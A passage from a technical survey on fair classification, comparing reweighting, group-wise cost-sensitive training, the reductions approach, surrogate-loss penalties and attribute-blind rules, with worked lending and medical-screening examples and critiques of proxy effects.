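Acceptance rates can differ between the groups even within the balanced data. Because group and label are independent there, the average class probability is the same in both groups, 0.44 in the example. But the acceptance rate depends on the share of people whose probability is above 1/2, which can differ widely between groups with the same average. After weighting, 56% of group 1 is in bands with a new probability above 1/2, compared with 23% of group 0.

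*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) gives a condition that removes this difference. If the features the model uses are independent of the group among people with the same label, then balancing makes them independent of the group altogether, and any classifier based on them has equal acceptance rates in the balanced population. But the lender's future applicants come from the original population. The earlier lender satisfies equalized odds by accepting 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. In balanced data, where half of each group repays, it accepts 60% of both groups, but among real applicants it still accepts 66% of women and 54% of men.

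This happens whenever the groups' shares of positives differ. Kamiran–Calders weights lower the share in one group and raise it in the other. If a classifier is better than chance in both groups, its acceptance rate rises with the share of positives, so returning to the original population raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, and rates that were equal in the balanced data become unequal. Asiaee and Aryan prove more generally that a classifier that is better than chance in both groups can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other exactly.

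Their result also means that weights that achieve demographic parity can stop achieving it when base rates change. Suppose a recession cuts the share of repayers in group 0 from 36% to 20% but does not change the share in group 1. The rule that accepted 40% of each group now accepts only 33% of group 0. The true positive rates do not change, so a lender who had equalised those would not need to correct anything. To restore demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates from recent applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, then correcting the scores and choosing new thresholds.

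*FairBalance* (2021) gives positives and negatives equal total weight within each group. The implied threshold for each group is that group's share of positives. In the weighted data, a group's acceptance rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, so groups with equal acceptance rates also have equal averages. The averages are equal in the original population too, because label shift does not affect either rate. This is a partial form of equalized odds, because one group can still have a higher true positive rate if its false positive rate is correspondingly lower. In tests with logistic regression on eight datasets, the paper's measure of the difference in averages between groups was close to zero on the training data.

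The schemes compare as follows in the two-group example:

| Weights | Repayers in weighted data, group 1 and group 0 | Implied thresholds | Accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% and 36% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 60 and 20 | 48 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 44% and 44% | 0.580 and 0.417 | 60 and 20 | 48 |
| FairBalance | 50% and 50% | 0.52 and 0.36 | 60 and 40 | 52 |
| Theorem 5.1 with t = 0.2 | 32% and 57% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 40 and 40 | 56 |

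To get equal acceptance rates here, the lender has to train on data in which group 0 repays more often than group 1, the reverse of the truth. Even with the smallest sufficient correction, where t is just above 0.1, the repayment rates in the training data are 46% for group 0 and 42% for group 1.

Kamiran and Calders' experiments on census records of 48,842 people fit this account. The positive label was an income above $50,000, and the share of positives was 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women. Reweighing and its random-sampling equivalent reduced the gap in predictions, but generally gave a worse combination of accuracy and discrimination than two more targeted methods. One changes the labels of people near the decision boundary. The other, preferential sampling, duplicates and deletes the rows nearest the boundary rather than random ones. With a nearest-neighbour classifier,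 it cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. It probably works better because it changes the data near the decision boundary. But preferential sampling also changes the distribution of features within each cell, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply and no formula gives the resulting thresholds.

### Who bears the cost of reweighting

When Kamiran–Calders weights do change decisions, they raise the threshold in the group with more positives. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on that group in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They had medical screening in mind, where a positive prediction leads to care and a false negative is a missed case.

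They simulated two groups, A and B. Whether a person had the condition depended on three features and on group membership, and the features had the same distribution in both groups. About 10% of group B had the condition. The rate in group A was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of these six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people, trained on 70% of each and tested on the rest. They trained six classifiers (two forms of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) with and without the weights, and kept the threshold at 1/2.

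When the condition was equally common in both groups, the weights made almost no difference. When prevalence differed, with logistic regression, the weights roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when group A had the lower prevalence and from 4.1 to 2.1 when it had the higher. The gap in false negative rates shrank much more, from 15.8 to 2.6 points in the first case and from 10.3 to 2.1 in the second.

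Part of this improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher prevalence:

| Group with the higher prevalence | Shift in its log-odds | Implied threshold | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the population, 13.5% against 10% | −0.26 | 0.57 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half, 13.5% against 10% | −0.16 | 0.54 | 3.6 points | 48 |
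| Half, 10% against 7% | −0.18 | 0.54 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Four fifths, 10% against 7% | −0.07 | 0.52 | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This increase accounted for 74% of the narrowing of the gap, and the majority's improvement accounted for the other 26%. When the group with the higher prevalence was the majority, the increase in its own false negative rate accounted for 15% of the narrowing.

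The threshold formula explains why a small group loses most. The weights move each group's log-odds towards those of the whole population. A large group mostly determines the population's log-odds, so its own are already close to them, while a small group's must move further. Ionescu and colleagues give the same explanation and note that the identity is exact only in large samples and for a logistic regression that fits the data correctly. The size of the shift is not the only factor. In the two rows with equal-sized groups, the shifts were similar, but the damage was greater in the second row, where more of the group's true cases were close to the threshold.

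The pattern was much the same for the other classifiers. When the minority had the higher prevalence, its false negative rate rose by 3.9 points (gradient boosting) to 6.2 points (the second form of logistic regression). The decision tree was unusual because reweighting increased the disparity it was supposed to reduce. Its false negative rates for that minority and the majority differed by 0.3 points before reweighting and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

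Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and every combination, as expected from the thresholds. Few minority members lose a positive prediction, and those who do have class probabilities between 0.5 and 0.57, so each change adds at most about 0.13 expected errors. The number of missed cases also hardly changes. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in the minority, the reported rates imply about 16 more missed cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. Someone who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would see an improvement with no drawback, so Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rates separately.

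This drawback comes from demographic parity and is not specific to reweighting. In the two-group example, the optimal rule for demographic parity refuses 20 of group 1's 52 repayers, up from 8, and 12 of group 0's 36, down from 20. Kamiran–Calders weights move the thresholds in the same direction but less far. The simulation matters because people often choose these weights to reduce differences in error rates, and may not realise that they are also partly enforcing demographic parity.

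All this assumes that the labels are correct, as they were in the simulation. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, for which American women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated. If such a group has more cases and they are recorded, reweighting lowers its predicted risk and more women go without care. If many of its cases are missing from the records, its prevalence appears too low. Reweighting then raises its predicted risk, which may partly correct the error. The same weights can therefore help or harm the same group, depending on whether cases are missing, which cannot be determined from the records alone. Ionescu and colleagues say that their results are not an argument against fairness interventions in general.

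The simulation is also simpler than most real data. Because the features had the same distribution in both groups, the group indicator was a model's only information about group membership. Clinical models often leave race out, and correlated features then carry some of that information, so reweighting may have a different effect. Ionescu and colleagues did not test other thresholds, other fairness methods or real patients.

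A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases in one group without missing more in the other can still use weights. Theorem 5.1 converts any pair of thresholds into training proportions, so the hospital can increase the weight of positives in the group with the higher false negative rate and leave the other group's data alone. Doing so produces more false positives. In the two-group example, raising group 0's true positive rate to group 1's 85% without changing any decision in group 1 would require accepting everyone in group 0's middle band and about 32 of the 60 people in its bottom band. This would produce about 71 errors in total, compared with 55 for the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity.

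## Putting group costs into the training objective

A lender that can change the training program can set larger penalties for some mistakes than for others, with different penalties for each group. It then doesn't need to repeat or discard past loans in the training data.

### The group-wise cost-sensitive risk

Zeng and colleagues replace the single cost c in the cost-sensitive risk with a separate cost for each group, equal to the threshold H_a that the lender wants for that group. Their Definition 5.2 adds up the costs over the groups:

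R_H(f) = Σ_a [H_a·P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0, A = a) + (1 − H_a)·P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1, A = a)].

By their Theorem 5.3, if the thresholds come from the formulas for a fairness constraint, the classifier that minimises this risk is the fair Bayes-optimal classifier, even though the minimisation itself has no constraint. The proof repeats the argument for a single threshold inside each group, with H_a in place of c, which gives

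R_H(f) = E[(1 − H_A)η_A(X)] + E[f(X, A)(H_A − η_A(X))].

Only the second term depends on f, and it is smallest when the lender accepts exactly the applicants with η_a(x) > H_a, which is the rule with group thresholds. The theorem covers t from zero to the value that removes the disparity.

In the example with two groups of 100, demographic parity leads to thresholds of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. For group 1's middle band, at 0.6, accepting costs 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and refusing costs 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the lender refuses. For group 0's middle band, at 0.4, accepting costs 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and refusing costs 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the lender accepts.

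These costs equal the factors by which resampling multiplies the four group-label cells. A program that minimises a sum of weighted losses produces the same model whether a weight of 0.7 is stored in the dataset or written into the loss function. Weighting the loss can therefore count as either pre-processing or in-processing. Kamiran and Calders call their weights data preprocessing. Zeng and colleagues, in the 2026 journal version of their paper, list resampling under pre-processing and group costs under in-processing.

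Definition 5.2 also sets how much one group counts relative to the other, which matters if both groups share a model of limited flexibility. Apart from a constant, R_H is half of R(f) + t·Dis(f) for every classifier under demographic parity, but not under equal opportunity. With equal-opportunity thresholds of 0.605 and 0.4, accepting a defaulter costs 0.605 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, whereas R(f) + t·Dis(f) assigns both errors the same cost. Dividing each group's costs by its H_a corrects this. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate model for each group, so each model needs only one weight per label, an option that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, supports. In simulations with 10,000 training examples and logistic regression, their method's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the theoretical best at every disparity level they tried.

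### A game that finds the prices

The lender still has to find t, the penalty on disparity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for finding it automatically. The method reduces the fairness problem to a series of ordinary weighted classification problems, handles several constraints at once and works with any family of models.

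For demographic parity, they require each group's acceptance rate to be within ε of the overall rate. This gives two constraints per group, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. Each constraint k gets a price λ_k of at least zero, and the Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the error rate:

L(f, λ) = R(f) + Σ_k λ_k·(violation of constraint k).

Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game over L, which is the classifier's error plus the sum of each constraint's violation times its multiplier. A violation is negative when the constrained quantity is below its limit. The learner chooses a classifier to minimize L, and an opponent chooses multipliers, totaling at most B, to maximize it. The opponent increases L by raising the multiplier of any constraint that the learner violates. If neither player can gain by changing its choice, the classifier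 is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints, apart from a small error due to the limit B.

The game runs in rounds:

1. The opponent starts with equal prices. The charges for "too high" and "too low" cancel, so the learner first trains on the original data.
2. The algorithm measures each violation on the training data and adds it to a running total for that constraint. A constraint's share of B grows exponentially with its total.
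3. The new prices become a charge δ_a for accepting anyone from group a. A negative charge is a reward.
4. The learner solves a weighted classification problem that includes these charges.
5. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the prices so far. It stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν, and otherwise returns to step 2.

Suppose the charge for accepting someone from group 1 has reached 0.4, with a matching reward of 0.4 in group 0. Refusing a repayer from group 1 costs 1 and accepting them costs 0.4, so the learner should accept, and the weight on a mistake is the difference, 0.6. Accepting a defaulter from group 1 costs 1.4 and refusing them costs nothing, so the weight is 1.4. In group 0 the weights are 1.4 for repayers and 0.6 for defaulters. Multiplying each weight by the number of people in its cell gives, in the same order, 31.2, 67.2, 50.4 and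 38.4. These are the weighted totals from the resampling recipe for demographic parity with t = 0.2. In general, the charge is t/p_1 in group 1 and −t/p_0 in group 0.

The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision. In the two-group example, the learner accepts 60 and 20 people while the charge is below 0.2, and 40 from each group once it is higher. If the lender permits a gap of 0.1 between the groups' acceptance rates, the first rule exceeds that limit and the second is stricter than necessary. The charge settles around 0.2, and the resulting mixture uses the first rule with a weight of about 1/4 and the second with about 3/4. It has a gap of 0.1 and 54 expected errors, the fewest possible for that gap. Mixing also solves the problem of ties, which resampling could not. For equal opportunity, the lender can apply a rule that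 accepts group 0's middle band with probability 10/13, and otherwise apply one that refuses it.

The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different answers. For lenders who want a fixed rule, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many possible charges and keeps the one with the best trade-off. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over one number, because the charges must satisfy p_1δ_1 + p_0δ_0 = 0. This is the same as searching over t. Equalized odds requires searching over two numbers with two groups and six with four groups, which they consider too much computation.

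Kamiran–Calders weights are one point on the grid for equalized odds. Although they were designed for demographic parity, they are generally not on the grid for it, because there the weights of a group's repayers and defaulters must add up to 2. In tests on four datasets, training with these weights produced classifiers on the trade-off curve, but often with substantial disparity, as expected from the thresholds the weights imply.

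Agarwal and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for the method, but it is loose. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, a group's acceptance rate may differ from the overall rate by about 0.10 more than the lender permitted, before counting sampling error. The algorithm stops as soon as it reaches ν, which could take about 26 million rounds in the worst case. A larger B tightens the fairness guarantee but can require many more rounds.

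### Negative weights

A large enough group cost t can make an example's weight negative. If group 0 makes up 10% of applicants and t is 0.15, the reward for accepting someone from this group is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. Accepting a known defaulter from the group has an error cost of 1 but also brings this reward, so the defaulter's weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With logistic loss, a negative weight can make training diverge, because the total loss keeps falling as the model gets that example more and more wrong.

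The remedy is to flip the label and use the weight's absolute value. The defaulter goes into the training data as a repayer with a weight of 0.5. When w is negative,

w·(error on label y) = w + |w|·(error on the opposite label),

where an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. The first term on the right is a constant, so both sides lead to the same best classifier. Agarwal and colleagues build this into their general recipe, in which each example's label is the cheaper decision and its weight is the absolute difference between the two costs.

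A flipped label means that, under the current group costs, the objective favours accepting this person even though they defaulted. It does not mean that the lender's records were wrong. If the model is flexible and can use group membership, it accepts everyone in group 0, and discarding the group's defaulters would have the same effect. But if a simpler model has to treat similar people from both groups alike, flipped examples push it towards acceptance and discarded ones do not, so the two methods can lead to different rules.

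Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, an open-source Python package. In their experiments, they used scikit-learn's standard logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as the learner. Both accept a weight for each example and need no information about the fairness constraint.

### Adding a smooth penalty instead

The usual in-processing method, which adds a fairness penalty to the loss and trains by gradient descent, can't use acceptance rates directly. They change only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The engineer therefore substitutes something smooth. Song and colleagues analyse a penalty that Zafar and co-authors proposed, which charges group 1 in proportion to its scores and rewards group 0 in the same way. If s is the score, with acceptance when s > 0, the objective for an applicant is

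logistic loss + λ·(1 − p_1)·s in group 1, and logistic loss − λ·p_1·s in group 0.

This penalty measures the difference between the groups' average scores. A few very high scores can raise a group's average even if the lender refuses most of its members, so the penalty can be zero when acceptance rates are far apart. The reductions approach measures the disparity in actual decisions in every round. But its theory assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for each weighted problem, whereas logistic regression minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth replacement for the error count. With either method, therefore, minimising the surrogate may not lead to the right decisions.

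### When a surrogate loss gives the right rule

For a plain cost-sensitive loss, the answer depends on two slopes. Let L₊(s) be the loss on a repayer with score s, and L₋(s) the loss on a defaulter. Song and colleagues restate a result that Scott proved in 2012. If both functions are convex and differentiable at zero, minimising the expected loss over all possible rules gives the correct threshold c, whatever the population, exactly when

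L₊′(0) < 0, L₋′(0) > 0 and c·L₊′(0) + (1 − c)·L₋′(0) = 0.

The last condition makes the expected loss flat at s = 0 for an applicant whose class probability is c, so neither decision is better. For an applicant whose probability is above c, the expected loss slopes downwards at s = 0, so the best score is positive.

Logistic loss has slopes of −1/2 for repayers and 1/2 for defaulters, so without weights it satisfies the condition only for c = 1/2. Weighting repayers by 1 − c and defaulters by c satisfies it for any c. For c = 0.7, the slopes become −0.15 and 0.35, and 0.7 × (−0.15) + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0. The same argument applies within each group, so group-wise costs work with logistic loss if the model is flexible enough.

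Adding a fairness penalty introduces another condition. Song and colleagues write the objective as L − λF, where F is a loss for guessing an applicant's group from the decision. Subtracting F rewards decisions that reveal little about the group. For demographic parity, they prove that the minimiser is the fair rule only if the two losses have the same gap between their slopes:

L₊′(0) − L₋′(0) = F₁′(0) − F₀′(0),

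where F₁ and F₀ are the fairness losses for members of groups 1 and 0. They also adapt Scott's conditions to the combined loss. The gap doesn't matter for a single loss, because doubling the loss leaves its minimum in the same place. But when the objective is a difference of two losses, doubling one changes the balance between them.

Logistic loss and the penalty above both have a gap of −1, so they match. Exponential loss, e^(−s) for repayers and e^s for defaulters, has a gap of −2. Combined with the same penalty, it gives the fair rule for λ/2 instead of λ. If this is the only mismatch, it matters to a lender who chooses λ in advance but does little harm to one who adjusts λ until the measured disparity is acceptable.

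### How large the penalty can be

The two-group example shows how the matched pair works. With logistic loss, the minimiser turns an applicant's class probability into a new score between 0 and 1:

S = η_1(x) − λ(1 − p_1) in group 1, and S = η_0(x) + λp_1 in group 0.

With λ = 0.3, group 1's scores fall by 0.15 and group 0's rise by 0.15. The scores in the top, middle and bottom bands become 0.65, 0.45 and 0.05 in group 1, and 0.95, 0.55 and 0.35 in group 0. A threshold of 1/2 accepts 40 people from each group, as demographic parity requires. While weighting multiplies the odds by a constant and this penalty shifts the probability by a constant, both can put the same applicants above 1/2.

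Unlike positive weights, the penalty works only up to a limit. At λ = 0.5, the new score of group 1's bottom band would be 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, but a probability can't be negative. The objective then has no minimum, and training pushes the model's scores for that band towards minus infinity. Removing the disparity in this example takes a λ of at least 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.4. But if some members of group 1 had a class probability of 0.01, the limit would be 0.02. Song and colleagues identify this as the main limitation of their theory, which doesn't apply beyond the limit.

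Below the limit, they use the matched logistic pair to bound the excess risk from imperfect training. If the surrogate objective is within 0.02 of its minimum, the fairness-penalised risk is within √(0.02/2) = 0.1 of its own minimum. These minima are taken over all possible rules, so a model that is too simple may never get close to them.

Their simulations agree with the theory. In the first, they combined logistic loss with demographic parity and set c to 0.5, λ to 0.6 and the fairness cost to 0.514, group 1's share of the population. They trained on 20,000 examples, repeated each run 20 times and varied one setting at a time. The excess risk was lowest at the matching value of each setting and rose steeply once λ passed its limit of 1.18. They had to confine the features to a bounded square because class probabilities would otherwise come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, making the limit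 zero. The second simulation used exponential loss and equal opportunity. It had no limit on λ because exponential loss grows faster than the linear penalty.

### A test on credit defaults

Song and colleagues also used 150,000 consumer credit records to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Here the positive label is the bad outcome, delinquency, which happened to 6.7% of borrowers. They compared borrowers under 25 with everyone else, and used age in training but not in prediction. They set the cost of a missed delinquency at four times that of a false alarm. A support vector machine, which uses a surrogate called hinge loss, missed every delinquent borrower without these unequal costs and 64% with them.

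| Model | λ | Gap in true positive rates | Cost-sensitive risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0 | 0.127 | 0.0401 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0399 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 0.489 | higher |
| Logistic regression | 0.4 | 0.0051 | close to its value at λ = 0 |

The penalty almost removed the gap without measurably increasing risk. Beyond λ = 1.1, however, the support vector machine's risk rose and its gap grew to nearly four times the original, so a larger penalty does not always mean less disparity. Song and colleagues explain that the slope of hinge loss is bounded, so a large enough penalty outweighs it and keeps raising the younger group's scores.

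The reported gap of 0.0015 is less precise than it looks. Only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and the reported shares imply that about 217 of them became delinquent. Detecting one more of those 217 would raise the group's true positive rate by about 0.005, and the sampling error of that rate is about 0.03. Song and colleagues also seem to have chosen λ = 0.9 using the same predictions from which they reported the gap. The data support a large reduction in the gap, but can't show whether it fell to 0.0015 or to, say, 0.03.

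### What the learner needs

Group costs work only if the weights affect the trained model. Weights may have little effect on a large neural network, which can fit every training example whatever its weight. If one model serves both groups, the training program must accept a weight for each example, not just each label, because a defaulter's weight depends on their group.

The lender also has to train repeatedly. A search over t or a grid of charges needs one fit per value, and the game can need two per round, because checking whether to stop means solving another weighted problem. Gradient descent on a smooth penalty takes a single run only if the lender already knows which λ to use. The best λ can differ between models. In the credit study, it was 0.9 for one model and 0.4 for the other.

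To choose between these fits, the lender should measure the disparity in each one's final decisions on unweighted data. Agarwal and colleagues show that the sampling error in accuracy depends on the size of the whole dataset, while the error in demographic parity depends on the size of each group, and the error in equalized odds on the size of each combination of group and label. Training adds further variation. When Zeng and colleagues used group costs to train neural networks on census data and aimed for zero disparity, the average disparity over 50 runs was 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.020.

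## Using the protected attribute in training but not in decisions

Group thresholds and group costs assume the lender can use each applicant's sex or race when it decides on the loan. Often the lender doesn't have this information or isn't allowed to use it. It may still know the groups of its past borrowers, and it can use them in training. The result is an attribute-blind rule, which gives two applicants with the same features the same decision regardless of their groups.

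### A threshold that depends on the features

A blind rule can't set one threshold for women and another for men. It can only respond to how likely someone with the applicant's features is to belong to each group. Let q(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) be the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group 1, and let η(x) be the probability of repayment without knowing the group. On average, accepting this applicant contributes q(x)/p_1 to group 1's acceptance rate and (1 − q(x))/p_0 to group 0's. Zeng and colleagues use the difference as the weight w and repeat the argument that gave the group thresholds. For demographic parity, the best blind rule accepts when

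η(x) > 1/2 + t·(q(x) − p_1)/(2p_1p_0).

Menon and Williamson derived a rule of this form in 2017 and published a revised version of the work in 2018. The threshold stays at 1/2 for applicants whose features reveal nothing about their group. It is higher for those who resemble group 1 and lower for those who resemble group 0. If the features identify the group exactly, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives one threshold per group, as before.

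To see the rule at work, add a district to the example with two groups of 100. Suppose four fifths of group 1 live in the north and four fifths of group 0 live in the south. Within each group and band, people in the two districts are equally likely to repay. The lender sees only the band and the district:

| Features | Group 1 and group 0 | η(x) | q(x) | Threshold at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
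| Top band, north | 32 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Top band, south | 8 and 16 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Middle band, north | 16 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Middle band, south | 4 and 16 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Bottom band, north | 32 and 12 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Bottom band, south | 8 and 48 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the lender accepts the top band and the northern half of the middle band. That is 56 people from group 1 and 24 from group 0, with 49.6 expected errors. At t = 0.2, it accepts the southern half of the middle band instead of the northern half. That is 44 people from group 1 and 36 from group 0, with 54.4 expected errors.

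A gap of 8 percentage points remains, although t = 0.2 removed the gap when the lender could see the group. The lender therefore has to search for t again, and the gap closes only when t reaches about 0.386. At that value, the northern top band is exactly on its threshold, and the lender refuses about 10 of the band's 36 members at random. The total is then 60.6 errors, compared with 56 for the attribute-aware rule.

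For equal opportunity, the lender instead needs the probability that someone who has these features *and would repay* belongs to group 1. Menon and Williamson show that the correction then multiplies η(x) rather than adding to the threshold.

### Fairness as the error of guessing the group

Menon and Williamson reached their rule by treating a fairness measure as the error of a second prediction problem. The second problem is to guess each applicant's group from the lender's decision alone, assigning everyone accepted to group 1 and everyone refused to group 0. Under the unconstrained blind rule, this guess is wrong for the 24% of group 0 who got a loan and the 44% of group 1 who didn't, so the average of the two error rates is 34%. The difference between the acceptance rates is always one minus twice this average, here 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

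Under demographic parity the average error is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. An error above 50% is no fairer, because the guesser could beat chance by reversing every guess. The lender must therefore keep the error from going far above or below 50%. Fair training then means predicting repayment well and the group badly, and the objective is the cost-sensitive risk of predicting repayment minus λ times the cost-sensitive risk of predicting the group. The fairness loss F in Song and colleagues' objective plays the same role.

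The framework also covers ratios of acceptance rates, which matter in American employment law. Federal agencies there use a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose wrongly guessing group 1 costs 5/9 and wrongly guessing group 0 costs 4/9. With group 1 as the more successful group, the ratio is at least 0.8 exactly when

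(4/9)·(group 1's refusal rate) + (5/9)·(group 0's acceptance rate) ≥ 4/9.

The unconstrained rule has a ratio of 24/56, or 0.43, and fails. At t = 0.2 the ratio is 36/44, or 0.82, and the lender passes, although a gap of 8 points remains. Requiring the ratio to reach a given level is equivalent to constraining a cost-sensitive risk, even though the ratio itself is not such a risk.

Menon and Williamson use the same framework to explain how much a fairness constraint raises the cost-sensitive risk. The increase is the distance between η(x) and c, averaged over all applicants, with zero counted for those whose decisions don't change. In the example, moving to t = 0.2 changes 40 decisions about people whose η(x) is 0.06 from 1/2. Each change adds 0.12 expected errors, for a total of 4.8. The increase is small when the lender can reduce the gap by changing decisions about applicants whose η(x)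 is close to c, and large when the features that best predict repayment also best predict the group.

The lender can apply the rule by training one model to predict repayment and another to predict group membership, both without a fairness constraint, and combining their outputs. It can then adjust λ without retraining either model.

### Four weights for a blind model

The lender can get the same rule from training data alone, by weighting the four group-label cells and leaving the group out of the model's inputs. For demographic parity, the weights are:

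| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 − t/p_1 | 1 + t/p_1 |
| Group 0 | 1 + t/p_0 | 1 − t/p_0 |

To check this, let m_ay be the share of all applicants who have features x, belong to group a and have label y. A model that minimises weighted errors accepts at x if the weighted repayers outnumber the weighted defaulters there. The difference between them is

(1 − t/p_1)m_11 + (1 + t/p_0)m_01 − (1 + t/p_1)m_10 − (1 − t/p_0)m_00.

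Collecting the terms in t gives

(m_11 + m_01 − m_10 − m_00) − (t/p_1)(m_11 + m_10) + (t/p_0)(m_01 + m_00).

Dividing by the share of applicants with features x turns the first bracket into 2η(x) − 1, the second into q(x) and the third into 1 − q(x). The result is positive exactly when η(x) is above the blind threshold. The model never estimates q(x) explicitly, but wherever group 1 is common, its weights dominate the sum and make acceptance less likely.

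At t = 0.2, repayers have weight 0.6 and defaulters 1.4 in group 1, and these weights are swapped in group 0. The northern middle band then has 8.0 weighted repayers and 10.4 weighted defaulters, so the model refuses applicants there. These totals are reversed in the southern middle band, so the model accepts applicants there. For equal opportunity, only the repayers' weights change, to 1 − t/p_11 in group 1 and 1 + t/p_01 in group 0.

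The relative scale of the two groups' weights doesn't matter for an attribute-aware model, but it does for a blind model, because a blind model adds the two groups together at each x. If the lender in the example multiplied group 1's weights by more than four, the few group 1 members in the southern middle band would outweigh the many group 0 members, and the model would refuse applicants in that band. Zeng and colleagues' theorem for the blind case therefore has a single constant for all four cells, while their attribute-aware theorem has one for each group.

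Their matching theorem for group costs contains a misprint that gives both kinds of error the same cost within each group. With two groups of equal size, all four costs would then be equal and the training would have no effect on fairness. The proof uses the correct version, with costs equal to half the weights in the table.

When t is larger than a group's share of applicants, one of that group's weights becomes negative. A blind model must then be trained with the labels of the negatively weighted examples flipped, as Agarwal and colleagues do, because discarding those examples would produce a different rule.

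### Several attributes and predicted membership

A lender may want to be fair with respect to both sex and race. It could require equal acceptance rates between the sexes and, separately, between races, or it could require equal rates across every combination of sex and race. The first requirement is weaker. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the lender accepts 70 white women, 70 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but it accepts Black women at less than half the rate of white women.

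*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* gives the best rule for both versions. For combinations, it treats each one as a group m with its own price λ_m. Under demographic parity the blind rule simplifies to accepting when

η(x) > c + Σ_m λ_m·[P(group m | x)/P(group m) − 1].

The bracket is 0 if people with features x are as likely as anyone else to belong to group m, and 1 if they are twice as likely. The same algebra as before gives two weights per group, or eight in this example. For separate constraints, the rule adds one such sum for each attribute.

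The practical difficulty is estimation, since ten yes-or-no attributes would define 1,024 groups. In the paper's experiments, making decisions without the protected attribute hurt performance more on the COMPAS data than on a larger set of census records. The paper suggests that COMPAS was too small to estimate both outcome probabilities and group membership accurately.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, also allow overlapping groups and more than two possible decisions. Their method takes the expected cost of each decision, adds an offset for each group weighted by the predicted probability that the applicant belongs to it, and chooses the decision with the lowest total. In the northern middle band, accepting has an expected error of 0.44 and refusing 0.56. With t = 0.2, the offset for accepting is 0.4 for group 1 and −0.4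 for group 0. Since 80% of the band belongs to group 1, the weighted offsets add up to 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. This raises the total for accepting to 0.68, above the 0.56 for refusing, so the lender refuses.

The lender finds all the offsets at once by solving a linear program. Xian and Zhao prove that a poor model of repayment reduces accuracy but need not break the fairness guarantee. The guarantee requires the model of group membership to be right on average among applicants with the same scores. Xian and Zhao list Menon and Williamson's method among those that need the protected attribute for each decision. This seems to be a mistake, because Menon and Williamson's main result covers decisions made without it.

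### Gains and losses through proxies

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object to methods that use the protected attribute in training but not as an input to the finished model. Such a model can favour one group only through features correlated with group membership, and these may be irrelevant to the decision.

The main example is a simulated set of hiring records. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary classifier was 96% accurate but hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A blind method with a fairness constraint raised this to 105% by giving applicants credit for long hair, while accuracy fell to 74%. As a result, it rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier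 would have hired and hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected.

Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in real applications to a graduate programme in computer science, after altering past decisions to simulate bias against women. The blind method changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women, whose records resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model rewards applicants for choosing fields in which women are already common, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those who choose machine learning. This could worsen the imbalance the model was meant to correct.

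The district example has the same defect. Each of the 20 members of group 0's middle band has a 40% chance of repaying. At t = 0.2 the lender accepts the 16 who live in the south and refuses the 4 who live in the north. The unconstrained rule accepted those 4, so the constraint harms some members of the group it is supposed to help.

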